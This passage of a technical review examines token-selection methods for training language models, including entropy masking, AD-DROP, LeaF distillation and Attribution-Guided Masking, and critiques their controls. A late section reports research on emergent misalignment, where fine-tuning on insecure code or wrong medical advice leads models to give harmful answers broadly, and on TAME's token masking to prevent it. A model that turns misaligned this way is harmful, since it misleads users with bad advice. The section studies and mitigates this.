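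The gradient seems to have contributed very little. With the Qwen model, selection by attention alone scored 48.45 and selection by the gradient alone 46.39, against 46.34 for random tokens. Mixing the two equally gave 48.65. Zeng and colleagues tried attention, the gradient and an equal mixture for each model, and report that attention alone was best for the two smallest. Their main results for those models would then not use the gradient at all. (Another of their tables has the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy changing with the layer that supplies the gradient, which could not happen with attention alone.)

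Summed attention has its own bias towards early positions, because in a next-token model every later token can attend to the first token, but no other token can attend to the last. Selecting the first 10% of each text would be a useful control.

### Entropy as a cheaper signal

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about a token before anyone checks the answer:

$$H_i = -\sum_v P_i(v) \log P_i(v)$$

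The entropy of a model's token prediction is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and high if it spreads the probability about evenly over many tokens. One forward pass computes the entropy at every position, with no backward pass or labels.

*Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* trained two sizes of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text. An already trained BERT supplied the entropies, and the program masked 15% of the tokens by different rules. These are averages over seven language tasks and two seeds:

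| Tokens masked | 109 million parameters | 29 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.3 | 70.9 |
| Highest entropy | 75.0 | 74.1 |
| Lowest entropy | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| Half highest, half lowest | 75.4 | 71.8 |
| Highest or lowest, by batch | 76.2 | 71.9 |
| Middle | 57.6 | 69.2 |

The last three averages for the smaller model are recalculated from the seven task scores, because the paper's printed averages of 64.2, 62.8 and 62.2 don't match those scores. The paper concludes from its printed averages that mixing high and low entropy hurts the smaller model, but with the corrected averages, both mixtures slightly beat random masking.

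Masking high-entropy tokens, the least predictable ones, worked best for the smaller model. For the larger model, masking the most predictable tokens worked nearly as well as masking high-entropy ones, so the gain can't come only from concentrating on uncertain words. The very low score for masking medium-entropy tokens looks like a failed training run, because the model was near chance on several tasks. With only two seeds, the smaller differences could easily be noise.

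Switching to the model's own entropies after a first phase with the trained BERT's added about one more point. A model that used its own entropies from the start learned very little, which is unsurprising because an untrained model's uncertainty carries no information about the text.

In diffusion models, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, hide uncertain tokens more often, whereas Chen and colleagues keep high-gradient tokens visible. Both worked with LLaDA. Xu and colleagues first mask the whole answer and compute each token's entropy. If the usual rule would hide every token with probability *t*, their method hides token *i* with probability

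$$t_i = 1 - (1-t)^{\beta_i/\bar\beta}, \qquad \beta_i = \sqrt{H_i}$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average of the $\beta_i$. At *t* = 0.5, a token with twice the average $\beta$ has a 75% chance of being hidden, and one with half the average has a 29% chance. The loss divides each hidden token's contribution by $t_i$, so all tokens still carry the same total weight on average. What changes is the context: the model more often has to predict uncertain words while other uncertain words are missing.

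Weighting tokens by their entropy raised the average score on two kinds of puzzle and two maths tests by 0.7 to 2.2 points over plain fine-tuning, across four training sets. Most of the 2.2-point gain came from a single number puzzle, where accuracy rose from 21.1% to 28.1%. Weighting tokens by their surprisal instead sometimes left the model worse than before fine-tuning. A token can be surprising because it is a typing error or an odd name, while high entropy marks a place where several continuations are reasonable.

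The two methods for LLaDA select different words, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Words such as "first", "since" and "so" had high entropy, while most of the words with the highest gradient scores were nouns and verbs.

In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) mask the predictable tokens. They train next-token models for many passes over a small set of specialised text. With 100 million tokens of mathematics, accuracy peaked after about 50 passes and then fell. The loss on the predictable half of the tokens stayed near zero, while the loss on the least predictable quarter rose again.

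The EntroDrop method replaces some predictable tokens in the input with an average embedding, more often as training goes on. It kept models improving for longer than dropout, weight decay or added noise did. Hiding a token here only removes it from the context, which makes the text harder to memorise, so the method is not the reverse of high-entropy masking, although it looks like it.

### Word counts and the masking rate

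Counting words is cheaper still. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose that in a million pairs of neighbouring words, "Hong" and "Kong" each appear 100 times and "Hong Kong" 95 times. The pair is then 9,500 times as common as it would be by chance, and its PMI is about 9.2. If a program masks only "Kong", the model can restore it from "Hong" without using the rest of the sentence.

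PMI-Masking, a 2021 method, masks whole phrases whose words tend to occur together, which deals with a kind of redundancy that leave-one-out misses. InforMask uses PMI to find individual words that are informative about the rest of the text. According to *Typhoon*, it improved factual recall and question answering. Neither method depends on the model's current state, so the counts can't go out of date during training, but they also don't reflect what the model has already learned.

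The simplest alternative is to mask more tokens at random. Wettig and colleagues found that masking 40% of tokens works better than masking 15% for larger BERT models, and that random masking works best at a higher rate than phrase masking or PMI-Masking. Comparing all methods at 15% may therefore favour the selective one. *Entropy-aware Masking* raised the rate to 40% for its own masks, with no significant gain, but kept its random baseline at 15%. A fair test would run random masking at its best rate, and finding that rate takes a few extra training runs but no importance scores.

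## Removing tokens that teach the wrong thing

The newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined relied on "Posting" and "Host", two words from email headers. A developer who finds such words may want to weaken their influence during training. *Typhoon* and SemMask use importance scores to concentrate training on informative tokens. The methods in this section instead treat a high score as a possible sign that the model relies on a token it should ignore.

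A high score alone doesn't show that a model is wrong to use a token. If the classifier depends equally on "Posting" and "atheist", a faithful method gives both the same score. Deciding which of the two the model should stop using takes other information, which can come from a person, a stronger model or a dataset known to be harmful, though some methods don't use any.

### Features that people mark as irrelevant

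Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, get the information from people. An annotator sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if feature *d* of example *n* should be irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. Apart from a small penalty on the size of the parameters, training then minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2$$

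where $p_{nk}$ is the probability of label *k* and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label. The first part is the ordinary loss. The second grows when the output is sensitive to a marked feature. The marked features stay in the input, and the model can still use them if they lower the first part enough. Ross and colleagues prefer this to deleting them because annotators make mistakes. They also considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be.

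Summing the log-probabilities over all labels looks odd, but it helps with saturation. With two labels and a logit *z*, the slope of the sum is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\Big[\log\sigma(z) + \log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\Big] = 1 - 2\sigma(z)$$

At *z* = 6, the slope of the summed log-probabilities is −0.995, while the slope of the probability is only 0.0025. A penalty on the probability's gradient would hardly affect a confident model, and training could shrink the penalty by making the model more confident. A penalty on the sum's gradient has the opposite weakness, because that gradient is zero when the model gives each label a probability of one half.

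To test the method, the researchers added a grey square to pictures of handwritten digits. Its shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits scored 55% on these. With the squares marked as irrelevant, its accuracy returned to about 96%. The researchers also attached flower measurements to records of breast tumours, so that either could predict the label. Accuracy was 92% with the flower data and 81% when they removed it from the test set. After training with the penalty, accuracy was almost the same with or without the flower data.

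The method may not need many annotations. A network trained on small artificial images, where either of two rules could tell the classes apart, always learned the same rule. Marking the pixels behind that rule in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made the network switch to the other rule. Fifty annotated images were enough when every training batch included some.

Choosing $\lambda$ is harder than usual because the validation data normally contain the same misleading feature as the training data, so a model that relies on the grey square would do very well in validation. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size. The benefit of any method for removing misleading tokens may likewise appear only on data from a different source.

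They also tried working without annotations. They trained a network, marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained another network to avoid them. On the digits, one round was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy. On the newsgroup posts, the only text in the study, test accuracy was unstable. The procedure finds a model that relies on different features, but that model isn't necessarily better, so a person still has to choose among the models.

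Correct annotations don't guarantee an improvement either. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, penalised gradients outside the diseased area in medical scans. They measured AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, over 20 seeds:

| Scans | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Liver | 0.809 ± 0.042 | 0.836 ± 0.017 |
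| Pancreas | 0.776 ± 0.019 | 0.783 ± 0.018 |
| Heart | 0.864 ± 0.032 | 0.877 ± 0.031 |
| Brain | 0.826 ± 0.026 | 0.798 ± 0.019 |

Simpson and colleagues summarise this as an improvement of 1 to 3%, which leaves out the drop on the brain scans. That drop is the clearest of the four changes relative to the variation between seeds. Perhaps the tissue around a brain tumour also carries useful information. They didn't test a penalty on random areas, so the gains on the other scans might come from smaller gradients in general.

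### Dropping what the model relies on most

AD-DROP uses no annotations. It assumes that a model trained on little data relies too heavily on a few features, and it blocks some of them so that the model has to learn from the rest. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *AD-DROP*, apply this to attention. For each token, an attention map has a row of weights that determine how much the token draws on every other token. Each training step works as follows:

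1. Run the model and note the label it predicts.
2. Compute the derivative of that label's logit with respect to every attention weight.
3. In each row, take the share *p* of weights with the highest derivatives, and block each of them with probability *q*.
4. Run the model again with those connections blocked, and train on the resulting loss.

The program alternates between training with blocked connections and ordinary training, switching after each pass through the data. Blocking a connection is milder than masking a token, because other tokens can still draw on "tedious" even if "film" cannot.

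Yang and colleagues compute scores for the predicted label because scores for the true label would leak that label to the model, a problem Madsen and colleagues met in their retraining tests. Using the true label gave worse results in all six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report.

These are the averages over eight language tasks from the GLUE collection:

| Model | Development set, ordinary | Development set, AD-DROP | Test set, ordinary | Test set, AD-DROP |
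|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.23 | 85.21 | 80.78 | 81.65 |
| RoBERTa | 86.69 | 87.98 | 84.14 | 84.76 |

The gains on the test set are about half as large as those on the development set. Yang and colleagues tried 81 combinations of *p* and *q* and chose the best on the development set, which probably inflated the results there.

They also replaced the gradient with other ways of choosing which connections to consider for blocking. Averaging their development results for the four smallest tasks gives:

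| How the program chose connections | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 76.53 | 81.45 |
| At random | 78.70 | 83.05 |
| Largest attention weights | 79.08 | 82.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 79.35 | 83.45 |
| Gradient | 79.65 | 83.63 |

Blocking connections at random produces 70% of the gain with BERT and 74% with RoBERTa, and using the gradient to choose them adds 0.6 to 0.9 points. These comparisons seem to come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only ordinary training and the gradient version with five seeds, and scores on individual tasks varied by up to 1.9 points between seeds. With BERT, the gradient version took 2.0 to 4.5 times as long as ordinary training, and the random version took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

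AD-DROP raised RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS only from 69.83% to 70.49%. HANS tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs on which shallow rules give wrong answers. If AD-DROP mainly stopped models from relying on the wrong things, it should help most on tests like this. On PAWS-X, another test with unfamiliar data, accuracy rose from 47.90% to 51.25%, but both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing on a yes/no question.

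Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks*, drop the highest-scoring 1% of features near the end of an image network during training. After this training, the highlighted area of the heatmaps grew from 1% to 14% of the image. But blocking whatever scores highest would spread the scores out even if the highest scores had originally been on the right features, so the growth isn't independent evidence that the network had relied on the wrong ones.

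### Comparing a student with its teacher

*Learning to Focus* gets its outside evidence from a stronger model and from the correct answers. Its method, LeaF, is for distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce a large teacher's outputs. The students were Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion, and their teachers had 70 or 72 billion.

LeaF looks at questions that the teacher answers correctly and the student doesn't. For each token, it takes the absolute value of the loss gradient in both models and rescales each model's values so that they run from 0 to 1 within the question. If the results are $\hat g_i^T$ for the teacher and $\hat g_i^S$ for the student, LeaF computes the difference and rescales it again:

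$$d_i = \hat g_i^T - \hat g_i^S, \qquad \frac{d_i - \min_j d_j}{\max_j d_j - \min_j d_j} \leq \tau$$

A token is a suspect if it meets this condition. The best thresholds $\tau$ were between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the model. Here is an example with made-up gradients for four words in a question about "Tom" and his "seven red apples":

| | Tom | seven | red | apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
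| Student | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Rescaled difference | 0.79 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |

The student is most sensitive to "red", which the teacher ignores, so "red" is the suspect. But the second rescaling discards the size of the disagreement, so "red" would still get 0 if all four differences were a hundred times smaller. Every question therefore has at least one suspect, even if the two models nearly agree.

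LeaF uses the gradient only to propose which tokens to remove. It then checks that both models answer correctly without those suspect tokens. This is the kind of direct measurement that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it tests what the developer wants to know.

LeaF removes one contiguous span of suspects at a time and adds each shortened question to the training data. The loss has one part for the full question *X* and another for the question without the span *A*:

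$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y \mid X)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(y \mid X \setminus A)\,\|\,p_S(y \mid X \setminus A)\big)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the answer *y*. The second part trains the student to answer without the misleading span. Neither part compares the student's answers with and without it, so the student learns to ignore the span only indirectly, by imitating a teacher that isn't misled. Real questions will still contain such spans. A loss that compared the teacher's answer to the shortened question with the student's answer to the full one would address this more directly.

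A second version also removes misleading tokens from the earlier part of an answer when the student is learning to write the rest. These are the average accuracies over three maths tests:

| Student | Plain distillation | LeaF, question only | LeaF, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 33.03 | 34.40 | 34.71 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 50.29 | 51.88 | 53.21 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 60.38 | 62.03 | 62.54 |

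On three programming tests, the second version averaged 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than plain distillation. The gains are consistent across models, but the paper doesn't report variation between training runs, and some gains come from only a few questions. For example, the smallest student's one-point gain on OlympiadBench, which has 674 problems, amounts to seven more correct answers.

### How much of the selection the check does

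LeaF's improvement doesn't show how much the gradient contributed. Suppose removing a random span had a 10% chance of correcting a wrong answer, independently of the other spans. Trying ten random spans would then find at least one that passes the check for about 65% of the questions ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), without any gradient.

Wrong answers may well be this fragile. In a preliminary experiment, removing suspect tokens raised the students' accuracy on maths questions by more than 20% without further training. But the experiment used only questions that the students had got wrong, so accuracy could only go up. Removing random tokens would probably have corrected some answers too, and the paper doesn't report how many.

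The paper does have a random control for training, which removes the same number of tokens from each question at random. The gradient version beat it on all three maths tests, and on two of them random removal was worse than plain distillation. So adding damaged copies of the questions doesn't by itself explain the improvement. But the description of this control doesn't mention the correctness check, so the random removals may not have had to pass it.

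The random tokens also seem to have been scattered, while LeaF removes whole spans, and poorly placed gaps can evidently cancel the benefit of a good selection. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, removing one span at a time gave 54.4% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but removing all the suspect tokens at once gave 49.2%, below the 50.0% from plain distillation.

A second control removed the tokens with the highest perplexity, which are the ones the model found hardest to predict. According to the paper, this control used the same data filtering as LeaF, which presumably includes the check. It did modestly better than plain distillation on two tests and about as well as random removal on OlympiadBench. The gradient version beat it on all three, which is the best evidence that comparing the two models' gradients adds something to the check. A control that removed random spans and kept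 only the removals that passed the check would show how much the comparison adds.

### Penalising the top quarter of every text

Attribution-Guided Masking uses neither annotations nor the check. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) wanted a sentiment classifier that works on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. They used four domains (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets), training on three and testing on the fourth.

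Harkare and colleagues first tried to predict which transfers would go badly by comparing integrated gradients between domains. Their drift score is one minus the cosine similarity of the average scores in the two domains. Three versions of it had correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 with the loss in performance. With only 12 pairs of domains, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible. One version compares only words that occur in both domains, and they offer a sensible explanation for its main weakness. The shared words are mostly general sentiment words such as "great", whose scores hardly change. The words that mislead a model are usually specific to one domain, so this version leaves them out.

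Their training method computes a version of gradient × input at the last layer of RoBERTa. If $h_i$ is the vector at position *i* there and $\mathcal{L}$ the classification loss, the score and the added penalty are

$$a_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} a_i^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ contains the quarter of the text's tokens with the largest scores in absolute value. An optional second penalty compares the text with a version in which other words replace the flagged ones, but it made no difference to the average result on tweets.

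Harkare and colleagues call the flagged tokens potentially spurious, but their method doesn't check whether they are. It flags a quarter of the tokens in every text, and "tedious" can be flagged just as a hashtag can. The penalty mainly makes the scores more even. Heatmaps from the trained model look flatter, with less weight on usernames and slang, but they show the same quantity that the penalty reduced.

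The main measure is the gap between performance on the training domains and on the new one, using F1, which combines precision and recall. These are averages and standard deviations over eight seeds:

| New domain | Tokens with the highest scores | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.017 ± 0.006 | 0.016 ± 0.005 |
| Products | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.018 ± 0.004 |
| Hotels | 0.031 ± 0.009 | 0.033 ± 0.009 |
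| Tweets | 0.244 ± 0.015 | 0.261 ± 0.020 |

Only the tweets show a noticeable difference. It is about 1.9 times its standard error, slightly short of the usual threshold for significance.

Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the random version has a weaker penalty. Suppose a text has eight tokens with scores of 4, 3, 1, 1 and four zeros. The penalty on the top two is (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5, while the penalty on two random tokens averages 3.4. The advantage on tweets could therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than better token choice. Raising the weight of the random penalty until the two penalties match on average would test this.

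The gap is also a poor measure of success. It ignores the sign of the difference, so a model is penalized for doing better on the new domain. This happened with the product reviews, where Attribution-Guided Masking had a smaller gap than the four established methods in the comparison but the lowest F1 of the five (0.935). On tweets its F1 was 0.706, about the same as three of the others (0.703 to 0.707) and above the fourth (0.688). Training took two to three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

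### Whether a last-layer score belongs to the word

The penalty treats $a_i$ as a measure of how much the model relies on the word at position *i*. This is reasonable at the embeddings, since each embedding represents only its own token. By the last layer, attention has mixed information between tokens many times. Most of the model's information about "tedious" may then be in the vector above "film", with very little left in the vector above "tedious".

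How bad this is depends on how the classifier uses the last layer. Some classifiers use only the vector of a special token at the start of the text, and Harkare and colleagues describe their pooled vector this way when they define the optional penalty. In that case, the derivative is exactly zero for every other position, because nothing after the last layer mixes the positions. Only the special token would have a score, and the penalty would apply to the text as a whole.

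Their heatmaps show different scores for different words, so the classifier probably reads more than the special token. If it averages all *n* vectors, the derivative is the same at every position. Writing *g* for the derivative with respect to the average, the score becomes

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\, h_i \cdot g$$

which measures how strongly the vector at position *i* points in the direction that changes the loss. The model could then satisfy the penalty by spreading the information about "tedious" over more positions while depending on the word as much as before.

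Bertoin and colleagues also compute their scores late in the network, partly because it is faster. This is less of a problem in their convolutional networks, where a position in a late layer still corresponds to an area of the image. To check the scores in a language model, a developer could hide the flagged tokens from the input and measure how much the output changes, or compute the scores at the embeddings and see whether they flag the same tokens. Harkare and colleagues report neither check.

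### Scoring tokens by what fine-tuning changed

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a language model behave badly in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They named this emergent misalignment. Presenting the same code as teaching material largely prevented the effect, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain it.

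Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, looked for the tokens responsible. Their data were 6,849 medical questions with fluent but wrong advice, containing 409,330 answer tokens. They started from a published Llama model with 8 billion parameters that similar data had already made misaligned. The changes from its fine-tuning, $\Delta\theta$, are stored separately from the original parameters $\theta_0$, so it is easy to run the model with and without them. The score of answer token $y_i$ is

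$$s_i = \log p_{\theta_0 + \Delta\theta}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If fine-tuning raised the probability of "completely" at some position from 5% to 40%, the score is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. Scoring every token in a text requires one forward pass through each of the original and fine-tuned models, and no backward pass.

This score treats a token as a prediction target and measures how much more likely training made it. It therefore suits loss masking, which also concerns tokens as targets. LIME and gradient saliency instead measure how an input token affects an output. For a small fraction of the update, the score is proportional to the dot product of $\Delta\theta$ and the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, rather than the embeddings. But a high score doesn't show that training on this particular token caused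 the damage. The probability of "completely" in one answer may have risen because the word appeared in hundreds of other answers.

Masud and Parvez therefore tested the scores by training new, smaller models. They left the text unchanged and masked the loss on the top 40% of answer tokens, or on a random 40%. Each trained model answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

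| Training | Llama, 1 billion: misaligned | Llama: coherence | Qwen, 1.5 billion: misaligned | Qwen: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.9 | 0% | 89.4 |
| All answer tokens | 8.6% | 73.8 | 4.5% | 71.3 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0% | 75.2 | 6.4% | 71.9 |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4% | 87.4 | 0.1% | 91.6 |

Misaligned answers fell from 69 in 800 to 3 for Llama, and from 36 to 1 for Qwen, when the masks came from a misaligned Qwen model's own scores. Each figure comes from one training run, and the confidence intervals account only for the choice of questions and answers. Still, the effect is large and appears in both model families, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

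### Why the mask worked

The result leaves open what the masked tokens had in common. A probability can't exceed 1, so the first term of the score is at most zero, and therefore

$$s_i \leq -\log p_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The right side is the token's surprisal for the original model. A token to which that model gave a 90% probability can score at most 0.105, whatever fine-tuning did to it. This limit helps explain the scores' 0.68 correlation with surprisal. Masking the top 40% removes many of the tokens the new model had the most to learn from, while masking a random 40% removes an average selection. Masud and Parvez acknowledge that the random mask matches the number of tokens but not the amount of loss, and they leave a surprisal-matched mask to future work.

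The new model may simply have learned much less. Its perplexity on held-out bad advice was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after ordinary training, and its alignment and coherence were close to those of the model before training. The perplexity of the model before training is missing. If it was about 13, the masked training had almost no effect, which would explain why it did no harm.

Masud and Parvez argue against this by measuring perplexity separately for each type of word. For medical terms, perplexity was 4.2 with the random mask and 5.4 with the top tokens masked. For words that express certainty, such as "perfectly" and "safe", it rose from 8.0 to 29.4. They conclude that the model learned the medical content but not the overconfident tone. But if the original model could already predict the medical terms well, their perplexity would be low whether or not the new model learned anything. A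 good test would be to stop an ordinary training run when its perplexity reaches 12.5 and count the model's misaligned answers.

The idea that overconfidence spreads the misalignment is less well supported than the effect of the mask. In the Llama scores, words expressing certainty were 2.4 times as common among the top 1% of tokens as in the data overall (measured by their share of the total score), and medical terms were much rarer. The pattern for certainty held among tokens of similar surprisal, but in Qwen, surprisal explained most of the pattern. The list of certainty words also includes very common words such as "not", "all" and "should". Masking only the listed words, which make up about 5% of the data, far less than 40%, would test the idea directly.

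It isn't yet clear when a developer would use this method. Computing the scores requires a model already misaligned by training on the data, and when every answer in a dataset is wrong, discarding the dataset is simpler. The method would be more valuable if it could remove harmful material from a mixed dataset and keep the useful material, but Masud and Parvez haven't tested that.

### What the random controls establish

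LeaF, Attribution-Guided Masking and TAME all beat random tokens on their hardest or main test, but they don't provide equal support for using the scores:

| Method | Evidence that the tokens are harmful | What the random control leaves open | Control that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeaF | Both models answer correctly without them | Whether the check and the use of whole spans explain the gain | Random spans that pass the check |
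| Attribution-Guided Masking | None beyond the score | Whether a stronger penalty explains the gain | A random penalty of equal strength |
| TAME | The data are known to cause misalignment | Whether masking any surprising tokens would work | Random tokens of equal surprisal |

TAME's control is the most convincing evidence that the choice of tokens matters, since masking a random 40% left the misalignment in place. It doesn't show that the score is better than surprisal, which needs only the original model. LeaF's random control is weaker evidence about the gradient, but its perplexity control partly makes up for that. Its correctness check would be a good reason to remove a span even if the gradient had chosen it badly. For Attribution-Guided Masking, the difference from random tokens is uncertain, and there is no separate reason to think that the flagged tokens teach the wrong thing.
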